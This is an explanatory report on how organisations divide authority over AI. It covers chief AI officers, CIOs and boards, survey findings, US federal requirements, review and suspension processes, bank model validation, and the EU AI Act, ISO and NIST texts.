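Board members and executives disagree less about who owns AI than their survey answers first suggest. About 90% of board members said that leading AI was the job of senior executives and the people who report to them. Among executives, 32% named the senior team as a group and 22% named the level below it, and both groups are covered by the board members' answer. Another 27% named individual business leaders and 17% named the heads of functions such as finance and legal, many of whom belong to the senior team. The executives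 were mostly giving a more detailed version of the board members' answer. The percentages are also rough, since there were only 108 respondents in all.

### Accountability without control

IBM reported in June 2026 that two-thirds of the CIOs and chief technology officers in a survey of 2,000 technology executives were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. About 70% of the executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track. Grover and colleagues found the same kind of gap in 2007, and the same caution applies because the executives are judging their own treatment. Full control is also a high standard. However a company divides authority, its CIO cannot fully control systems that depend on an outside supplier's model.

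Chief AI officers have a similar complaint. IBM (2026) surveyed 1,667 AI leaders and found that only 18% had full control over AI investment decisions. When performance data showed a chance to improve results, 29% said their organisations quickly changed decisions and resources, while 40% said their organisations discussed it but acted late. Only 61% said their organisations had clearly defined decision rights over AI and applied them consistently. Joanne Wright, an IBM executive, writes in the foreword that the outcomes these leaders answer for "often depend on decisions made by others".

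In IBM's 2025 survey, 61% of chief AI officers controlled the AI budget. An officer can control an AI budget and still need the finance chief's signature for a large investment, and the 2026 sample includes heads of AI, who are often less senior. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results therefore doesn't show that chief AI officers lost most of their power in a year.

IBM also identifies a "high-impact" group of AI leaders who report that 63% of their projects have measurable business results, against 43% for the rest. In this group, 96% said they stop or cut failing projects even when a senior executive sponsors them, compared with 46% of the others. IBM selected the group for its stronger reported results, and the same people described both their results and how they handle failing projects. Authority to stop projects might well improve results, but leaders of successful programmes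 may also find it easier to stop the occasional failure.

In May, IBM advised chief executives to give the AI officer authority over priorities, standards and "funding gates", the points at which a project needs approval for more money. Business leaders would remain accountable for results. Wright's foreword suggests that many companies do nearly the opposite, holding AI leaders accountable for results while others decide on funding.

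### Joining an existing hierarchy

None of the nine decisions at the fictional insurer belongs to a chief AI officer. If the insurer appoints one, it must take a decision right from someone else, create a new one, or give the officer only the right to be consulted.

The chief AI officer's place in the hierarchy affects which disputes the officer can win. An officer who reports to the CIO can get data and engineers quickly. But if the officer thinks that the insurer relies too heavily on one AI supplier, the officer has to persuade the boss who chose it. The claims director may also see the officer as just another representative of IT. An officer who reports to the chief operating officer is closer to claims but further from the people who run the systems. Schmitt favours placing the officer close to the chief executive, where the officer can deal with the other executives as an equal.

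That leaves the chief executive to settle any dispute the others can't. In a January 2026 BCG survey cited by CDO Magazine, 72% of chief executives called themselves their organisation's main decision-maker on AI. A chief AI officer who reports to one of them may have excellent access to the chief executive but make few decisions.

Budgets cause a similar problem. Suppose the insurer spends £10 million a year on AI, of which IT spends £4 million on platforms, the departments spend £5 million and the AI officer has £1 million. The claims director wants to spend £600,000 on letting the triage system refuse more claims, but the AI officer thinks it isn't ready. With a budget of only £1 million, the officer can't stop a project that the claims department pays for. If the officer controls all £10 million, the claims director is responsible for claims results but can't fund the system that produces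 them.

A funding gate is a compromise in which the claims department keeps its money but needs the chief AI officer's approval to spend more than, say, £100,000 on an AI project. If a project fails, the claims director can still blame late approval, and the officer can still blame poor management. The gate also misses AI that arrives as a new feature in software the company has already bought, because nobody requests funding for an AI project.

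Standards are the most likely source of conflict with the CIO. IMD recommends that the CIO keep authority over architecture, and IBM recommends that the AI officer set AI standards. If both executives followed this advice, each would have authority over the rule on which models may connect to the claims records. The insurer could leave all architecture with the CIO and give the AI officer the deciding vote when joint decisions, such as whether to release a system, are deadlocked. This would give Stuart's coordinator a formal right while taking little authority from anyone else. It would still not satisfy Schmitt's third proposition unless the officer also had a budget and a seat on the top team.

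A chief AI officer's work history also affects how they share authority with other executives. When the asset manager AllianceBernstein created the post in 2024, its chief executive and chief operating officer chose Andrew Chin, who had been both chief risk officer and chief data scientist there, according to Fortune. Someone with that background already understands two of the competing claims to authority over AI from experience, while an outsider has to learn the business while negotiating with the people who run it.

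### Posts required by the government

The White House requires US federal agencies to have chief AI officers. The Biden administration created the post, and at least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. In April 2025 the Trump administration's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for agencies, replaced the Biden memorandum with its own, M-25-21. The new memorandum kept the post and gave any agency without an AI officer 60 days to name one.

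According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, the memorandum also requires agencies to have AI governance boards and compliance plans and to participate in a Chief AI Officer Council. Senior officials chair the boards, and OMB chairs the council. Agencies thus have to combine the two responses Schmitt describes: a dedicated post and a committee of existing executives.

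When a rule requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, nobody has to argue about whether the post should exist. However, the rule applies regardless of need, so an agency that uses AI to sort letters must appoint an officer just as one that uses it to assess benefit claims must. An agency can also comply by giving the title to its existing chief information officer, which leaves authority divided among its executives exactly as before. An auditor could easily confirm that an agency has named an officer, but would have to follow particular decisions to learn whether the officer ever changed one.

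The federal post also combines two duties that can conflict. Brookings describes the officers as responsible both for compliance with AI policies and for championing their agency's AI strategy. The White House (2025) announcement of the new rules quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal CIO, complaining that "unnecessary bureaucracy" had slowed agencies' use of AI. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that the rules allow waivers for high-impact uses when an agency can justify them. An officer whose superiors want faster adoption has an incentive to see many waivers as justified.

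### Whether the post will last

Sceptics often compare chief AI officers with the chief digital officers whom many companies appointed about a decade ago. Tim Crawford, who advises CIOs, told IBM that companies had rushed to hire digital chiefs from outside, that some of these hires were not "in tune with the business", and that the main work often fell back on the CIO. According to a March 2025 Forbes article, AI posts "frequently dissolve within two years".

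Schmitt's tenure data contradict the Forbes claim. About 74% of dedicated chief AI officers were still in the job after 24 months, so companies can have abolished at most about 26% of the posts by then. Schmitt puts the median tenure at 37 months for dedicated officers and 48 months for executives with combined titles.

The shorter figure is easy to produce by mistake. If a company appoints ten people on the same day, and two leave after 16 months while eight are still there after two years, the median tenure of those who have left is 16 months, but this leaves out the other eight. Schmitt gets 16 months from the real data by counting only the 43 of 177 dedicated officers who have left. A Kaplan–Meier estimate is better because it also uses the time the others have served so far.

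The 24-month figure is more reliable than the medians. Schmitt could observe someone for 37 months only if they had started by July 2023, when few organisations had such an executive, so the later part of the estimate depends on a small group of early appointments. If BoardEx is slow to record departures, all the tenures will look somewhat too long.

None of this settles Crawford's claim that the work eventually returns to the CIO, which could take five or ten years. Two other results in the census are relevant to it. Of the 310 organisations whose first AI executive had a chief-level title, 52 had no such executive in August 2026. Some may have abolished the post, and others may have a successor whom BoardEx had not yet recorded. (The number of organisations with a current AI executive is also 310, but they are a different group.) Only seven organisations had switched between a combined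 title and a dedicated post, three to the dedicated post and four to the combined title. Schmitt predicts that combined titles will turn into dedicated posts as AI becomes more central to companies, but there is no sign of that yet.

Executives' own forecasts are little help in predicting who will gain influence at the others' expense. In IBM's survey of chief executives, everyone whose company had a chief AI officer expected the influence of that officer and every other member of the senior team to grow by 2030. In Deloitte's *Blazing the AI trail* (2026), 94% of chief data and analytics officers expected their own influence to grow within a year.

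IBM also found that 85% of chief executives want every head of a function to become a technology expert in their field. If that happened, the claims director could judge a model's error rates without help, and the chief AI officer would have less explaining to do. Departments would still have conflicts, such as the one over a safeguard worth £100,000 to the insurer but £5,000 to marketing. Once settling these conflicts had become routine, a company could give the work to its CIO, chief operating officer or chief risk officer, as Schmitt's fourth proposition allows, provided that executive also got the authority to make marketing pay for the safeguard.

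## Who reviews AI systems and can stop them

An executive who has promised savings from an AI system is badly placed to judge whether it is fit to use, and so is the team that built it. Many organisations therefore have other people review a system before its release, and some let those reviewers reject it or shut it down later. Whether reviewers can use these powers depends on details that are missing from organisation charts, such as whose permission they need to switch the system off.

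### From registration to suspension

A hypothetical retail chain receives 40,000 job applications a year. Its personnel department wants to buy a system that reads them and ranks the applicants, so recruiters can start at the top of the list. The personnel director would be the system's business owner, and the IT function would connect it to the recruitment database. The chain also has a small risk team, a privacy officer and lawyers, none of whom report to the personnel director or the CIO.

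| Step | Who acts | How it stalls or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Business: the personnel department | Ranking arrives as an update to software the chain already has |
| Sorting by risk | Independent: the risk team | The department describes the system as harmless |
| Checks | IT (security) and independent staff (privacy, legal) | Each check waits for the one before |
| Approval | Business and independent: the personnel director and the risk team | A "pilot" spreads without approval |
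| Monitoring | Business (who gets hired) and IT (faults and changes) | The project team breaks up after release |
| Incident | Whoever notices, then the risk team | Staff work around the fault and tell nobody |
| Suspension | Business or independent staff decide, IT carries it out | Nobody is sure who may give the order |

Registration depends on the personnel department, because nobody else knows what it plans to buy. The risk team then decides how closely to look at each proposal. Suppose the chain's departments register 200 proposals a year, and a full review takes ten working days while a quick one takes half a day. Fully reviewing every proposal would take 2,000 days, a year's work for about nine people. If the risk team gives only 30 proposals a full review and the rest a quick one, the total falls to 385 days, which two people can manage.

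But the team sorts proposals by how the departments describe them, so a department that wants a quick review has a reason to play down what its system does, for example by writing that it "helps recruiters organise their work". A factual question, such as whether the output could affect who gets a job, is harder to answer misleadingly.

Security staff, who usually work in IT, check what the system can reach and how an attacker might misuse it. The privacy officer checks the use of applicants' data, and the lawyers look at discrimination law and the contract. If these checks take two, three and two weeks, they take seven weeks in sequence but only three if done at the same time. None of them establishes whether the system ranks good applicants highly. The personnel department has to test that itself, with help from IT, and the test is easy to forget when three specialists have already signed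 off.

Reviewers are often short of time. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 37% of respondents said they had too few resources for the AI governance work they needed to do. The report is by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. When a review is slow, the department may start a pilot in one region. By the time of the approval meeting, twenty shops may depend on the system, and rejecting it would be much more expensive.

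After release, the supplier updates the model, and nobody registers the update as a new proposal. In November a recruiter notices that nearly all applicants with a gap in their work history are at the bottom of the list. The recruiter tells a colleague, and they start reading the applications at the bottom by hand, which helps applicants in their office but hides the fault from everyone else.

November is also when the chain hires its Christmas staff, so the personnel director would prefer to wait. IT can turn the system off in minutes but has no authority to do it. The risk manager may have the authority but can't log in. Reading 600 applications a day by hand, at three minutes each, takes 30 hours, or about four recruiters. A false alarm would mean doing that work unnecessarily, but each day of waiting would put 600 more people through a faulty ranking. The chain could therefore let the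 personnel director, the CIO or the risk manager each stop the system alone, and require the personnel director and the risk manager to agree before it restarts.

The same rule would work badly for some systems. Switching off a system that blocks fraudulent payments lets the fraud through, so whoever switches it off needs another way to block those payments.

### The three lines model

Organisations commonly describe this division of work with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line, set rules and check its work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their work.

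At the retail chain, the personnel department is in the first line because it uses the ranking and is responsible for the hiring. The risk team and the privacy officer are in the second line. Internal auditors would check whether the risk team had tested the ranking, what it found, and whether anybody acted on that, but would not test the ranking again themselves.

The IT department does both first-line and second-line work. The Institute's model counts back-office work as part of the first line, so the engineers who connect and run the ranking system belong there with the personnel department. But IT's security staff write the rules on which systems may hold applicants' data and check that other people follow them, which is second-line work. Both groups report to the CIO. If the CIO has promised the system for October and the security staff want another month of tests, the CIO has to choose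 between them while being responsible for both delivery and security. The gateway team at Fontys ICT had a similar double role, since it ran the service and also judged requests for exceptions to its rules.

A company could move its security chief out of IT to report to the chief risk officer. This removes the conflict of interest, but the security staff may then hear about technical changes late. The company could instead leave them in IT and let them take disagreements directly to the risk team. This costs almost nothing, but someone has to be willing to bypass their boss. A third option is to treat all of IT as the first line of defense and have the risk team check its work, which requires people on the risk team who can test a model.

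Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in the book preprint *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose that a council set the limits, such as the value above which a person must review an AI agent's action. Engineers would build and run the software that enforces the limits. They would be accountable for the software being in place and working, but not for the limits. An AI governance officer would turn the council's decisions into detailed policies and report to the chief executive, not to the technology function. The proposal directly addresses the CIO's conflict of interest, but the book gives no example of an organisation that has tried it.

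In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the LIBOR rate-rigging scandal, found that the three lines in banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. It also found that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. The retail chain's risk manager would be in the same position in November if the personnel director could ignore the request to stop.

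### How banks review their models

Banks have the most developed form of independent review, which they apply to models such as those that estimate credit losses. The US guidance of April 2026, which replaced SR 11-7 of 2011, centres on "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who also bring about changes, from a model's development to its monitoring. These reviewers need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

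Suppose a bank's card department uses a model to set customers' credit limits. A modelling team built it, and a validation group under the chief risk officer reviews it. The bank first records the model in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing. It then judges how material the model is, based on how much business relies on it and what it is for. Models that manage financial risk or help the bank meet regulations generally rank higher. The credit limit model gets a full review, but for a model that predicts branch visits, the bank might only record that it exists and watch for changes in its use.

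The validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, then compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose it gave 20,000 customers a 3% chance of default, so the bank expected 600 defaults, and 840 occurred. The bank can rebuild the model, recalibrate it or apply a correction to its output, called an "overlay". Here the overlay would multiply each estimate by 1.4. The card department may well object, because higher estimates mean lower credit limits and less income. The outcome then depends more on the validators' standing in the bank than on their statistics.

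Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The guidance accepts that an urgent business need may sometimes justify using a model before it is validated. Under the guidance, a careful bank then tells the people concerned about the model's limitations, restricts its use or monitors it more closely. The retail chain could treat its pilot the same way, limiting it to three shops and ending it on a set date unless somebody approves it.

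Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, but generally does not repeat the validators' work. This arrangement closely matches the three lines, with the card department and the modellers in the first, the validators in the second and the auditors in the third.

SR 11-7 was clearer than the 2026 guidance about who can stop a model. It stated that control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models, while the 2026 section on roles has no such sentence. The new guidance still warns about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and the people who validate them, but it states that the quality of validation depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure". That is reasonable, since a separate department can do careless work, but it also gives a validation group less written support when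 the card department wants to keep using a model.

Other organisations can copy only part of this. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied it, announced a request for information on how banks use them. Organisations also can't compare predictions with outcomes they never see. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The retail chain never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, but it could interview 200 people chosen at random from the bottom half of its ranked list. If managers would hire 20% of them and 25% of those at the top, the ranking adds very little.

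Suppliers' models are even harder to review, because the supplier may not reveal the code or the training data. The guidance still expects banks to validate these models, themselves or through an outside party, by studying their design and performance and monitoring their results. A large bank can demand information about the model in a contract, but a retail chain buying a standard product may have to rely on its own tests.

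### Committees that advise and committees that decide

Companies often give the approval step to a committee, because no single reviewer knows enough about security, privacy, law and the business. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a council with members from data, security, privacy, AI governance, technology, legal and business, plus one outside member.

A business owner may go ahead against the opinion of an advisory committee, but a committee with the power to decide can refuse. Darapaneni and colleagues think only the second should be called a council, because "a council that can recommend but not decide is a committee". Part of their reason is that courts will treat decisions about how much risk to accept as the organisation's own, so the body that makes them should have the authority to do so. They apply the same test to technical checks, and consider an evaluation that can't block a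 release to be only a report.

The argument against deciding committees is that they make it hard to blame anyone. Nine people approve the retail chain's ranking system. The lawyer relies on the security staff for security, the security staff on the personnel department for the quality of the ranking, and the personnel director on the committee. When the ranking fails, each can show that they did their part. The Commission on Banking Standards heard this defence from bankers so often that it called it the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the novel in which all the suspects are guilty. The book's own table of responsibilities makes the council as a body accountable for four of seven control functions, including the rules on when a system must stop.

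The two concerns are compatible if the committee's power is a veto. The personnel director proposes the system, signs for it and answers for the hiring. The committee can reject the system, but approving it doesn't relieve the director of responsibility. The committee should also set general limits more often than it decides single cases. If it reviews eight proposals a month, it can handle 96 a year, fewer than half of the chain's 200. If it sets the rules for sorting proposals and reviews only the 30 riskiest, it has time to read them.

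Mastercard sorts projects in a similar way, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. A central team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects from every department and concentrates on those that use personal information or could harm people or the company's reputation. The team grew out of the privacy and data strategy functions, which worked together for almost five years before the company merged them into one programme in 2022. Potentially high-risk projects go to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders. Its co-chairs are the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer, so one has a professional interest in caution and the other in using the data. The report describes the team and the council as advising departments on how to reduce risks. It does not say whether the council can refuse a project, the power that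 would distinguish it from a committee as Darapaneni and colleagues use the term.

The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS relies more on people across the business. Its Data & Trust Office writes the policies, and executives in each part of the company appoint data stewards, who help their colleagues submit AI impact assessments and find suitable data. Any employee can join a "Purple Team" that tries to break new tools and suggests fixes before release. A Responsible AI Squad, which began as an informal group of engineers, policy staff and risk staff, meets monthly to look at new uses. The office also worked with the technology team to build a platform where staff can use approved models under TELUS's control.

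In the three lines model, the stewards are first-line staff who do some of the preparation for the second line. This should shorten the review queue, since assessments arrive in better shape. But a steward reports to an executive whose project is under review, which makes it awkward to recommend against the project. Both companies supplied the accounts of their own programmes, and neither describes a project that reviewers stopped.

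The same report found that respondents whose organisations had AI governance committees were less likely to complain of an unclear mandate or a board that didn't understand AI. It attributes this to the committees, but the causation could easily run the other way, because a board that understands AI is more likely to set up a committee.

### What laws and standards require

Four texts come up most often when organisations decide on internal roles for AI:

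| Text | Status | What it requires or advises on roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, for organisations that use high-risk AI | Competent people with authority oversee the system, and the organisation monitors it and suspends it if it presents a risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Voluntary standard that auditors can certify | Top management assigns responsibilities and authority, and the organisation carries out internal audits |
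| ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) | Guidance for boards | The governing body stays accountable for the organisation's use of AI |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, "Govern" (2023) | Voluntary US framework | The organisation documents roles and lines of communication, and executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |

Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives in full, is the only one of the four with the force of law. It covers high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants. Organisations must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. A recruiter without the authority to overrule the ranking would not qualify. Organisations must also make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative, keep the system's automatic logs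 for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work.

The Act also requires an organisation to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when staff follow the instructions. The organisation must inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

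Article 26 does not specify who inside the organisation should carry out these duties, and on oversight it explicitly preserves the organisation's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". In the retail chain, the duties would fall to several departments. IT holds the logs, the personnel department deals with applicants and workers' representatives, and the lawyers would probably write to the authorities. No department is an obvious choice to suspend use of the system, so the chain would need to name somebody before the first incident.

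An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product safety laws. One reason was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by then.

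The rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A company that buys a ranking system in 2027 may not have to follow Article 26 for years, until the supplier significantly redesigns the system. The same regulation rewrote a duty that covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

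ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to control it. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities and authority, including responsibility for ensuring that the management system meets the standard and for reporting on its performance. The organisation must also assess risks and the possible effects of its AI systems on people, and choose internal auditors who can be impartial. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) notes that the standard does not require a dedicated AI executive. BSI, the British standards body, sells training in the standard, so it had no obvious reason to understate the requirements.

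ISO/IEC 38507 applies the board-level approach of the general IT governance standard to AI. It advises boards to take responsibility for how their organisation uses AI, rather than assigning that responsibility to the AI system. Because it is guidance, an organisation can't fail an audit against it.

The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the most specific of the voluntary texts. Its "Govern" part calls for an inventory of AI systems, training, documented roles, and policies that distinguish the roles of people who work with AI from those of people who oversee it. The "Measure" part recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The "Manage" part calls for organisations to assign responsibility for deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its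 intended use.

None of the four texts divides decisions between business units and the IT department. An organisation could comply with all of them whether the personnel director, the CIO or a chief AI officer approved the ranking system. They do require or advise organisations to write down who is responsible, which at least makes them discuss any disagreement about it before something goes wrong.

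### How many organisations review their AI

BSI combines figures from three studies. It commissioned a 2025 study of over 850 business leaders in eight countries. Foundry, a technology publisher, surveyed 662 IT leaders and 249 business users for its March 2026 study. The AI Company Data Initiative's study covers 3,000 companies. Separately, the IAPP and Credo AI surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024.

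| What organisations have | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A formal approval process for AI | 53% | Foundry |
| Formal processes that control AI use | 47% | BSI |
| A committee that deals with AI governance | 39% | IAPP and Credo AI |
| AI risk assessments | 30% | BSI |
| AI impact assessments | 28% | AI Company Data Initiative |

About half of the organisations say they have some formal control over AI, and fewer than a third assess its risks or effects. In BSI's survey, at least 17% have formal processes but no risk assessment. Without a risk assessment, reviewers can check that a form is complete and a budget is available, but they have little basis for refusing a system.

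The sponsors all benefit from interest in AI governance. BSI and the IAPP sell training, Credo AI sells governance software, and Foundry's readers buy technology. This probably affected the samples more than the answers. People who answer a survey on AI governance are more likely than others to work on it, and 77% of the organisations in the IAPP's survey said they were working on it. The committee figure also includes committees that discuss AI among other topics. The rates across all companies are therefore probably lower, although growth in the two years since the IAPP's survey may have made up some of the difference.

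These figures count processes and don't measure refusals. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest more informative tests. An organisation's controls pass if they refuse and record a forbidden action planted as a test, and its evaluations pass once they have blocked a release. They consider a refusal rate that falls to zero a warning, because the check has probably stopped running.
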